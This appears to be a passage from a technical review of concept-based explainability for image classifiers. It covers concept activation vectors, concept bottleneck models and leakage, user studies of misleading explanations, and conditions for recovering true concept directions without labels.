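A cosine of 0.11 is small, and two kinds of vascular structure do have something in common, so the low accuracies are at least as good a reason for doubt. The TCAV scores still looked sensible. Irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, the confounders were often not significant, and the scores were much the same under both choices of counterexample. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless advise against interpreting either set of clinical scores, because they doubt that the CAVs represent the concepts they are named after. Nobody knows which features this network uses, so the case cannot prove that a particular score is wrong, but it does show that an explanation can agree with medical knowledge even when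 the vectors behind it are barely more accurate than guessing.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, have since worked out in general how counterexamples shape a CAV. They treat the CAV as a random vector, because it depends on which images the analyst happens to collect. Let the concept examples have mean embedding $\mu_2$ and covariance $\Sigma_2$, and the counterexamples $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$. For a CAV computed as the difference between the two group averages, with $n_2$ and $n_1$ images,

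$$\mathbb{E}[w]=\mu_2-\mu_1,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w)=\frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1}+\frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}.$$

The counterexamples influence the expected CAV as much as the concept examples do. More images or repeated runs reduce random variation, but not any bias from the source of the images. Schnoor and colleagues show that two other ways of computing a CAV behave almost identically when the groups are of equal size: measuring from the overall mean, and ridge regression with a strong penalty on large weights.

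They also tried to shift the scores on purpose. For a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs, they chose whether the sensitivities of three classes should be mostly positive or mostly negative, then adjusted the CAV to push them that way. Both the sensitivities and the TCAV scores moved. This attack is a worst case because it works directly in the embedding space. No one has yet measured how far an honest but careless choice of pictures would move a score.

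### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids the search for directions in a finished network, because its designers build named concepts into it. The first part, the concept predictor $g$, turns an image $x$ into one score for each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "long bill". The second part, the label predictor $f$, receives only these scores and predicts the class:

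$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

If the label predictor is linear, a concept's contribution is its score times its weight, as with the last-layer neurons in the jack-o'-lantern example. The concept names are more reliable here because training pushes each score to match human labels for its concept. Users can also intervene by correcting a score and rerunning the label predictor.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train such a model. In independent training, each part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the concept predictor is trained first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising $\lambda L_c+L_y$, where $L_c$ is the error on the concepts, $L_y$ is the error on the class, and $\lambda$ is the weight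 given to the concept error.

However, the concept predictor is also a classifier trained on labelled examples, so correlated concepts can mislead it just as they mislead a CAV.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023). One of their datasets was CUB, the standard test for CBMs, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used 112 of its labelled attributes as concepts. For each pair of concepts, they compared the model's accuracy on images with both or neither to its accuracy on images with only one. A model that detects each concept from its own evidence should be about equally accurate on both groups. On CUB, accuracy on images with only one concept fell as the correlation between the concepts rose. The pattern reversed for strongly negative correlations.

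Their other real dataset was GTSRB, a collection of 50,000 images of German traffic signs. Only 18 of its 903 concept pairs had enough varied images for the comparison. Heidemann and colleagues examined the digits 1 and 2, whose labels have a correlation of 0.64. When they erased a 1 from a sign, the scores for both digits barely changed, and when they erased a 2, both changed. Yet the comparison of accuracies had suggested that "2" was the concept the model had learned badly. The researchers suggest that other correlated features of the signs explain the contradiction.

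To control the correlations, they generated images containing two to four solid shapes drawn from six kinds. In each training set, one pair of shapes appeared either together or not at all. They then tested the model on images without that link.

| Shapes linked in training | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second | Lowest accuracy for an unlinked shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 82.3% (sphere) |
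| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% (cylinder) |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 97.6% (cylinder) |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% | 99.2% (cube) |

An icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles. In the first row, the model seems to have learned only the torus and used it for both scores, so an explanation that credited the icosphere would be crediting the wrong shape. If every test image held two to four different shapes picked at random, an "icosphere" score based only on whether a torus was present would be right about 44% of the time, close to the 43.1% that Heidemann and colleagues measured. This is the clearest case of false credit so far, because the experimenters controlled which shapes were in the pictures.

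A perfect correlation is an extreme case, since the labels for the two shapes are then identical and the model cannot learn which score belongs to which shape. With the full training data, accuracy for the icosphere began to fall at correlations of about 0.9, and with less data it began to fall at lower correlations. In one model, trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89, erasing the shape revealed the fault, as did comparing images that contain both shapes or neither with images that contain just one. An ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal it.

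Two simple remedies helped. Training a separate network for each concept largely removed the damage to unlinked shapes. In the cube-and-torus case, accuracy for cylinders rose by 21.1 points. Giving more weight in training to images that contain only one of the linked shapes raised accuracy for icospheres from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94, but this remedy requires that some such images exist.

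### Evidence from the wrong part of the picture

Many concepts refer to a specific part of an image, so a score for "red tail" should depend on the tail. Researchers can test whether it does without knowing anything else about the model. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Heo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three ways.

First, they trained CBMs on simple images of triangles and squares. Each concept described the object in one region, and the objects were independent of each other. They then searched for changes outside that region that would alter the concept's score. They could change the prediction in at least 40% of cases, and deeper networks were more vulnerable. But they placed no limit on the size of the changes, and neural networks are easy to fool with changes designed for the purpose. The result shows that the scores are fragile, but it is weaker evidence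 that they rely on the wrong region in ordinary images.

Tests that cover parts of real photographs are closer to normal use. On CUB, covering the body part that a concept describes changed its score about as much as covering an unrelated part. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, covering the object that a concept describes changed the scores by only five percentage points more than covering another object.

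The third test used only ordinary images from the simple dataset. Raman and colleagues varied what share of the possible concept combinations the models saw in training. Until the models had seen about 75% of them, changing one object could alter the score for another. Adding more images of combinations already seen in training would not necessarily help, because the models had already learned those perfectly.

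Raman and colleagues also prove that a concept predictor can be accurate without looking at its concept at all. Suppose that the model already knows some concepts perfectly, and that $s$ different facts about them each predict the new concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Each fact holds in at least a share $\beta$ of images. Then a predictor that uses only the known concepts can have an error of at most

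$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s .$$

The second term covers the images in which none of the facts holds. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.3$ and $s=10$, the bound is about 0.08, so the predictor could be right 92% of the time without examining the concept. The theorem guarantees that such predictors exist, but not that training finds them. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a predictor examines the concept when the list of correlated concepts is long. Raman and colleagues also found that the extra weighting proposed by Heidemann and colleagues did not make the models rely on the right regions.

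Part of the reason is that most CBM research uses a processed version of CUB's labels, in which all images of a species have identical concepts (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). If most photographs of a species show a red tail, every photograph of it gets that label, even if the tail is out of view. These labels agree with the annotations of the individual images only about 82% of the time. A model that recognises the species and looks up its usual attributes can therefore score 100% on the concepts without finding any of them in the picture. CBMs reach about 95% on these labels, which is more than they would score by correctly reporting what each image shows.

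Saralajew and colleagues then built a model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see exactly where its evidence came from. When they trained it on the species-wide labels, the strongest patch was in the right place for 80% of the head concepts they tested but only 18% of the body concepts. Despite the small patches, the model often used the head, which identifies the species well, as evidence for the body, wings and tail. When they trained it on labels for individual images, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but only 8% for tail concepts and 4% for leg concepts.

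### When a score carries more than its concept

A concept score can also be correct about its own concept and carry extra information. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose that a model must tell jack-o'-lanterns from street scenes, that half the pictures in each class contain fire, and that the model gives these fire scores:

| Picture | Contains fire | Fire score |
|---|---|---|
| Jack-o'-lantern | Yes | 0.9 |
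| Street scene | Yes | 0.6 |
| Jack-o'-lantern | No | 0.4 |
| Street scene | No | 0.1 |

If a score above 0.5 means "fire", every score correctly indicates whether fire is present. Fire is equally common in both classes, so its presence doesn't help predict the class. But the exact score reveals the class, and a sufficiently flexible label predictor can use it. An explanation would then credit fire with a prediction that fire could not have supported. If a user corrected the scores to exactly 1 or 0, this extra information would be lost and the model's predictions would be no better than chance.

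Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, $I$, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the predicted score $\hat c_i$, the true concept $c_i$ and the class $y$, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$CTL_i=\max\left(0,\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before seeing any concept. In the fire example, the true concept gives no information about the class and the score gives all of it, so the leakage score is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It is high if two predicted scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

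Ordinary accuracy can miss severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on synthetic images of coloured solids, and both had concept and class accuracies that rounded to 1.000. The models differed only in $\lambda$, the weight given to the concepts in joint training. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ lost no class accuracy, while the one with $\lambda = 0.01$ lost 67 percentage points. Across six synthetic datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this kind of drop in accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.84.

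More weight on the concepts reduced leakage but did not remove it. Leakage was usually worse when the list omitted concepts that the task needed, or when the label predictor was too simple for the true relation between concepts and class. In both cases, extra information in the concept scores can help the model predict the class. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 and training the two parts independently prevents leakage as Parisini and colleagues define it. Saralajew and colleagues caution that when concept labels are assigned to a whole species, even a list of zeros and ones can identify the species.

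The leakage score compares only amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about. If a "fire" score tracked darkness instead, and darkness revealed no more about the class than fire does, the concepts-task score would be zero. Interconcept leakage may reveal the substitution if darkness is also on the list. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of standard tests, pairs the concepts-task score with a purity measure, which checks whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other.

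A leakage score near zero may also mean that the model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on synthetic data, with one training run each. A standard CBM had a concepts-task leakage of 0.052, and two later designs with richer concept representations had 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design had 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so its scores could be free of leakage without explaining the prediction.

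*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the picture or its class, and then retrains the model. A model that predicts through the meanings of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier type, which gets its concepts without human labels, leaked strongly. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) changes the training itself by penalising information about the image that the concepts do not need for the task, and reports much less leakage in six kinds of CBM.

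Concept embedding models replace each concept's single number with a vector before passing it to the label predictor, but the user still sees only a number for each concept. Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors held information about the class and about other concepts at every setting they tried. Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect on CUB, using labels for individual images. The model identified the species with 67.5% accuracy, but a classifier that received only the visible scores reached 52.2%. In a version trained on species-wide labels, they also blurred the body part that a concept describes. This changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, but lowered the concept score shown to the user by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1.

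Some of the extra accuracy may be legitimate. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the human annotations of each image, the best reached 37.5% accuracy. The annotations contain errors, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, but the result suggests that the listed concepts alone cannot account for the accuracies above 70% that researchers commonly report on CUB.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts this and argues that a practical model must get the missing information from somewhere. It treats leakage as benign if the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that an intervention changes, and the rest supplies what the concept list lacks. The paper tests a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. Training repeatedly inserted the true concepts and penalised wrong class predictions.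 The model reached 73.3% accuracy on CUB, against 47.6% for one restricted to the 22 concepts, and detected the concepts almost as well. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the restricted model. Two training runs of the restricted model agreed on an average of 4.5.

This is good evidence that extra information need not distort the weights on named concepts if it has a separate channel. The explanation is then incomplete, because it omits what the 500 unnamed values contribute, but it can still credit the named concepts correctly. That requires the 22 scores to respond to the concepts they name. Neither detection accuracy nor agreement between weights can establish this, since both models could be inferring a tail colour from the head. Blurring the tail, as Saralajew and colleagues did, would test whether they are.

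## Do people draw false conclusions from entangled explanations?

Entangled explanations do harm when people believe and act on them. Leemann and colleagues write that users' understanding depends strongly on how well a representation separates its underlying components. They cite a user study by Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*.

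### Sliders that change several things at once

Ross and colleagues used generative models that turn five numbers into an image. In each puzzle, participants had to make a starting image closely match a target image by moving five sliders, one for each number. They could skip a puzzle after 30 seconds of trying. In one model, each slider controlled a single property, such as size or rotation. In an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them, each slider changed several properties at once. A variational autoencoder, whose training encourages some separation of properties, fell in between.

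Fifteen crowdworkers solved puzzles with simple shapes, and another 15 with curves made of a straight line plus a wave. Everyone tried all three models. The separation score below is 1 if each slider matches exactly one property.

| Model | Separation, shapes | Puzzles solved, shapes | Separation, curves | Puzzles solved, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
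| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| One property per slider | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

People did best with the one-property model even though it could reproduce every curve exactly. This counts against an explanation Ross and colleagues considered, that the autoencoder was harder because it can produce a wider range of images, which leaves more to search through. In a further study of handwritten digits with 105 crowdworkers, people solved 73% of the puzzles when one control set the digit, and 38% with an ordinary autoencoder.

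Of the user studies discussed here, only this one varies entanglement itself. But participants did not have to say what drives a prediction, the sliders had no names, and a number on the screen showed how close they were. They also knew they were struggling, since they rated the autoencoder for shapes 6.9 out of 7 for difficulty. A user who reads that "fire" contributed to a prediction gets no such warning. The study is good evidence that entanglement makes a model hard to understand, but it does not show that entanglement leads people to draw false conclusions with confidence.

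### Blaming a feature the model ignores

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people directly which features a network uses. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks that differ in leg position. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also correlated with the type of animal, but its posture and the background colour were not. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to find out what the network had learned. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for the animal's colour and 3.9% for the shape of its blocks. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, in no consistent direction.

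The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept 192 after excluding those who misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Each participant saw one type of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant, so guessing would average 50% correct. One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. Another saw counterfactuals, series of pictures showing how an image would have to change for the network to change its answer. The third group saw automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by example pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

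| Attribute | Does the network use it? | Correct with picture grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

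People who saw concepts did worse than guessing. Four in five called the background relevant, and two in three dismissed colour. The task was hard partly because colour, shape and posture all occupy the same region, so highlighting the animal doesn't show which of them matters. One participant wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". But Sixt and colleagues did not measure whether the concept directions were mixed, and the concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), so entanglement may explain little of the confusion.

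The counterfactuals provide more direct evidence. The researchers made them by moving each embedding along the classifier's weights, which also changed the background slightly, by 0.045 compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 62 people in this group, 21 noticed the background change, and 12 of those 21 wrongly concluded that the background was relevant. This is the closest thing to a measured rate of false blame, although the researchers did not plan the effect or vary its size, and participants saw pictures instead of named contributions.

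The counterfactuals could also have misled people about how much each attribute matters. They changed block shape by 0.624 and colour by only 0.440, even though colour affects this network more. Anyone who ranked the attributes by how much they visibly changed would have put these two in the wrong order. Participants answered only "relevant" or "irrelevant", so the study can't show whether anyone made this mistake.

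### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to people who are not looking for it. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on an artificial signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures, and the researchers told one group in advance that such signals were possible. Participants saw TCAV scores, heat maps, influential training images or only the model's predictions.

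Without the warning, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 3 among people who saw any of the explanations and 4 among those who saw only predictions. With the warning, the median fell to 2 among people who saw TCAV scores but stayed at 3 among those who saw other explanations. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the warned TCAV group rejected the faulty classifier.

TCAV depends on a person choosing the right concept to test. In models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores for ordinary anatomical concepts were much the same whether or not the model relied on a hospital tag, so a user who didn't test "tag" couldn't tell from the scores that there was a problem. TCAV was also poor at detecting reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for blur.

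These results are about a missing concept. A mixed one could be worse because it gives the user a false lead instead of none, as when a "fire" CAV contains some darkness. The study can't show how often people would follow that lead, because a recommendation doesn't show which feature they blamed. It may not even show whether they found the fault, since Sixt and colleagues found in their pilot studies that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

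### How many concepts can people use?

An analyst could try to avoid overlooking concepts by testing hundreds of them, but people struggle with long lists. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 crowdworkers photographs of scenes with either a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example images. People with a list ticked the concepts they saw in the photograph. A formula turned the ticks into scores for four possible classes, and the researchers took the highest-scoring class as the person's prediction of the model's output.

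| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Model output predicted correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Guessing would give 25%. The researchers used only images for which the correct ticks would lead to the model's actual output, so the errors with concept lists came from people's ticks, not from the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of about 32 concepts, which is a rule of thumb, since recognition fell gradually, prediction hardly changed, and nobody did the task with 64. The limit is also based on participants' preferences, as 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% wanted 64.

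The study did not vary entanglement, but it suggests a practical conflict. A short list of concepts is easier to use but more likely to leave out the concept that matters.

An exploratory analysis in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) suggests that wrongly detected concepts also led people to reject correct predictions. When users could edit the detected concepts, the errors had almost no effect on their accuracy. Editing helps if the model detects fire in a picture without any, but it would not help if the fire score is correct but also carries information about darkness, because the user would see nothing to correct.

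### Catching the error by looking at examples

In the jack-o'-lantern case, looking at pictures suggested that the concept was darkness. Perhaps users can correct a bad label in the same way, but they have to notice what the pictures share, consider that the model may be using it, and find pictures that show it without the labelled concept, or the reverse.

People often miss the property that an explanation's examples share if it seems unimportant. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had seen, and participants had to name the concept. When the snippets shared only a surface feature, such as red clothing, just 41.9% of the names mentioned a surface feature. Some participants wrote only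 "person" or "man".

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people see a shared background as a warning sign. An instruction video told 59 participants that if concept images are too similar, the AI may fail on other images. The participants then saw five concept images for each decision by a simulated AI and rated the AI from 0 to 100. If all five images repeat the background of the original photograph, the AI may be relying on that background. Yet average ratings did not differ significantly between repeated backgrounds (55.0) and varied ones (53.6). Of the participants, 67.8% were indifferent, 23.7% preferred repeated backgrounds and 8.5% preferred varied ones.

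Müller and Klausing point out that participants may have rated how well the pictures matched the danger rather than what the AI was using. They also never asked participants whether the AI used the background, so some may have noticed the repetition without lowering their rating. But real cases should be harder, because jack-o'-lantern photographs are dark in many different ways, while the study's backgrounds repeated almost exactly.

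The picture grid in the study by Sixt and colleagues is the best evidence for examples. It led to far more correct answers than the concepts did, probably in part because people could compare pictures of both animals across the full range of the network's certainty. Even so, only 59.2% of the people shown the grid recognised that colour mattered. Many of the others expected a relevant colour to appear in every picture of one animal, and dismissed colour when they saw exceptions. A user who expects every jack-o'-lantern photograph to be dark could make the same mistake.

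To find contrasting cases, people often have to choose new inputs. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring features in language models, describes a user looking for features related to superheroes. The user tested one promising feature on new text and found that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. The user could not have separated these two meanings by looking only at superhero texts.

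Ross and colleagues also found that people can match examples without understanding them. In a second task, participants saw examples with low, medium and high values of one slider and had to place a new example in the right group. For the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the entangled autoencoder and 65% with the one-property model. People who thought aloud during the task said they simply matched the pictures by eye.

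Many recent user studies rely on similar judgements. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched image concepts and described them in a word or two, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people named concepts and picked out the image that did not belong. The 38 people who completed the survey for *FaCT* (2025) judged whether concepts were interpretable. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated how well concepts fitted the images. These tests can reveal meaningless concepts but can miss misnamed ones.

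### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how often people blame the wrong concept because a direction mixes concepts. Leemann and colleagues measured how well their methods recover the true components, but left the effect of better concepts on the final explanations to future work.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI that classifies time series, so they knew exactly which part of each series it used. They gave 200 people heat maps that overlapped this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions in 20 more. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but there was no conclusive difference between 100% and 85%, so small errors may do little harm. Some people predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the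 AI used. An experiment on whether people credit the wrong concept could follow this design, but it has to ask what caused each decision as well as for a prediction.

For concepts, researchers could generate scenes in which they control darkness and fire separately, and simulate a classifier whose jack-o'-lantern score is 2 × darkness. To mix the explanation by a known amount, they could rotate the two concept directions by an angle $\theta$ and keep the names:

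$$c_{\text{dark}}=\cos\theta\,z_{\text{dark}}-\sin\theta\,z_{\text{fire}},\qquad c_{\text{fire}}=\sin\theta\,z_{\text{dark}}+\cos\theta\,z_{\text{fire}} .$$

The weights that reproduce the score are $2\cos\theta$ for reported darkness and $2\sin\theta$ for reported fire. For a dark street without fire, the contributions are $2\cos^2\theta$ and $2\sin^2\theta$, which always add up to the true score of 2.

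| Rotation | Contribution of "darkness" | Contribution of "fire" |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 15° | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| 30° | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each participant would see explanations at one angle and then say which concept caused the classifier's mistakes. They would also predict the classifier's output for new scenes and choose training pictures to fix it. The new scenes must include bright ones with flames and dark ones without, because someone who wrongly blames fire could otherwise predict well. Some people will blame fire even at 0°, since jack-o'-lanterns contain candles. The increase in that share at larger angles would measure the harm from entanglement. Repeating the test with a classifier that uses only fire would show whether people resist an explanation that contradicts their expectations.

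The experiment also needs a group without explanations, because a bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people who trained with uninformative heat maps predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately than people who trained without heat maps. To test whether examples correct the error, the researchers could show some participants a gallery of pictures for each concept and let others create their own test scenes. If only those who create scenes stop blaming fire, looking at examples is not enough, and users need to be able to test their suspicions.

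## When can the true concept directions be found without labels?

Every invertible mixture of the concepts gives the same total, so checking that contributions add up to the output cannot show whether concepts are mixed. Without labelled examples, a discovery method must find the true directions using some other property, which is reliable only if no mixture shares that property. Leemann and colleagues therefore ask for a proof that the method identifies the components, meaning that, under stated assumptions, it always returns directions whose readings match the true components one to one, apart from their order and scale.

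They call this a minimal requirement for concept discovery. If a method can return mixtures even when researchers know the true components, they have no reason to trust it on ordinary photographs, where the components are unknown. Passing the test is not enough, because a proof covers only the networks and images that satisfy its assumptions. An analyst who relies on the proof also needs reason to believe that the assumptions hold for the network and images being studied.

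Finding the true directions without labels requires some assumption. Suppose that the amounts of darkness and fire are independent, that both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that their directions are perpendicular. The embeddings then form a round cloud in the plane of the two directions. This cloud looks the same from every angle, so the embeddings fit the true axes no better than axes rotated by 30°, and more images don't help. This kind of ambiguity also arises in practice. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same sparse autoencoder can extract very different concepts from the same data when only the random starting values change.

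### Recovery from the statistics of the components

Leemann and colleagues first show that two classical methods can identify concepts, under conditions that are hard to meet.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for perpendicular directions along which the readings are uncorrelated. It identifies the components if they are uncorrelated, have different variances, and add perpendicular vectors of equal length to the embedding. To see why, let $Q=MD$ be the mixture that the method leaves behind. Both $M$ and $D$ only rotate or reflect the space, so $Q$ does too, and the covariance of the readings is

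$$\mathrm{Cov}(Qz)=Q\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)\,Q^\top .$$

PCA makes this matrix diagonal. $\mathrm{Cov}(z)$ is already diagonal, and its diagonal entries are all different. The only rotations or reflections that keep such a matrix diagonal are those that reorder the axes or flip their signs. If two variances were equal, the variance would be the same in every direction in the plane of those two axes, and any rotation within that plane would also keep the matrix diagonal.

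PCA cannot recover correlated components even if the network encodes them at right angles. If darkness and fire each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their sum has variance 3 and their difference has variance 1. The sum and difference are uncorrelated, so PCA returns "darkness plus fire" and "darkness minus fire" instead of the two original concepts. Leemann and colleagues also consider a perpendicular encoding unlikely in practice.

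Independent component analysis (ICA) allows the components to add vectors at any angle, as long as $D$ has full rank, but the components must be fully independent and at most one can be Gaussian (follow a bell curve). The proof first rescales everything to variance 1, which leaves only a rotation or reflection to determine. It then uses Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem that if at most one component is Gaussian, any rotation that mixes the components makes the readings dependent.

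For example, suppose darkness and fire are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a test for correlation would accept them as concepts. But whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference is 0, so the two are dependent and ICA rejects them. If darkness and fire were instead independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, their sum and difference would also be independent, and ICA could not distinguish them from the originals.

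Independence is a strong assumption for concepts, which are often correlated. For example, images of jack-o'-lanterns tend to be dark, and the colour of a bird's wings is often related to the colour of its head. When the true components are dependent, they don't meet ICA's independence criterion, so the method selects other components.

### Recovery from the way components change an image

The other two results make no assumption about how often components occur together. They use the pixels that each component affects.

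Let $g$ be the process that turns the components $z$ into an image. Its Jacobian $J_g$ is a table of sensitivities, with one row per pixel and one column per component. Each entry gives how much that pixel changes when that component changes slightly. The process has disjoint mechanisms if no pixel responds to two components, which means that

$$|J_g(z)|^\top\,|J_g(z)|\ \text{ is diagonal for every } z,$$

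where the bars replace each entry with its absolute value. A component may affect different pixels in different images, so a bird's wing can move around the picture, as long as it never shares a pixel with a component such as the colour of the head.

An analyst does not have $g$, only the trained encoder $f$, which turns images into embeddings. Leemann and colleagues therefore assume a **faithful encoder**. The components can be recovered from its embeddings, with $f(g(z))=Dz$ for some $D$ of full rank. The encoder is also "lazy", meaning it ignores small pixel changes that no change in the components could produce. The analyst can then compute the encoder's Jacobian $J_f$, the sensitivity of each number in the embedding to each pixel, and look in it for traces of $J_g$.

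The small network from earlier, in which neuron 1 is darkness + fire and neuron 2 is darkness, shows how this works. Suppose that darkness affects only background pixels and fire affects only flame pixels. Darkening a background pixel then raises both neurons equally, so its sensitivities are proportional to (1, 1). Making a flame pixel more flame-like raises only neuron 1, which gives (1, 0). These are the two encoding directions, and each can be read off from a single pixel. Inverting the matrix that has them as columns gives the decoding directions:

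$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

PCA could not have returned these rows because they are not perpendicular. The calculation would be the same even if nearly every fire in the data were in a dark scene. Leemann and colleagues give the general version as an exact solution. They take one image, pick as many pixels as there are components so that the pixels' sensitivities are linearly independent, and invert the matrix of those sensitivities.

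Their proof shows that only the true components, up to reordering and rescaling, pass the test. For a faithful encoder, the correct directions have sensitivities that cover separate sets of pixels, as the components themselves do. Suppose a method instead returns a concept that mixes darkness and fire. Since the concepts must be linearly independent, at least one other concept also contains some darkness or fire. Those two concepts then respond to some of the same pixels, so their sensitivities overlap and they fail the test.

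Real sensitivities are noisy, and a solution that depends on a few pixels would inherit their noise. For trained networks, Leemann and colleagues therefore minimise the average overlap over many images:

$$\mathcal L(M)=\mathbb E_x\left\|\,\mathrm{arn}[MJ_f(x)]\;\mathrm{arn}[MJ_f(x)]^\top-I\,\right\|_F^2 .$$

The operation "arn" takes absolute values and scales each row to length one. The product then holds the overlap between every pair of concepts, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between this product and the identity matrix $I$. The algorithm has four steps:

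1. Compute the encoder's Jacobian for each image and store it. The encoder itself stays fixed.
2. Start with $M$ equal to the identity matrix, so that the first concepts are the axes of the embedding.
3. For a batch of images, compute the loss and adjust $M$ slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat, for 20,000 steps in the main experiments, and return the rows of $M$ as the concept directions.

In the mixture used earlier, reported darkness contains half the fire and reported fire contains half the darkness. On two background pixels and two flame pixels, the sensitivities are (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). Their overlap after scaling is 0.8, which appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is $2\times0.8^2=1.28$. The loss for the true components is 0. Analysts can also use the loss as a partial check, because if it stays well above zero after training, either an assumption is false or the optimiser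 has not found the solution.

### Components that share pixels

Many components do share pixels. Widening a bar in an image changes both of its edges in the same way, and moving the bar sideways changes them in opposite ways. If the two edges respond equally strongly, the effects on them are (1, 1) and (1, −1). These overlap completely, but their inner product is 0, so they are at right angles. Leemann and colleagues adopt a condition called independent mechanisms from earlier work on generative models. It requires only that the effects be at right angles, which means $J_g^\top J_g$ must be diagonal, without the absolute values. The matching loss also leaves out the absolute values.

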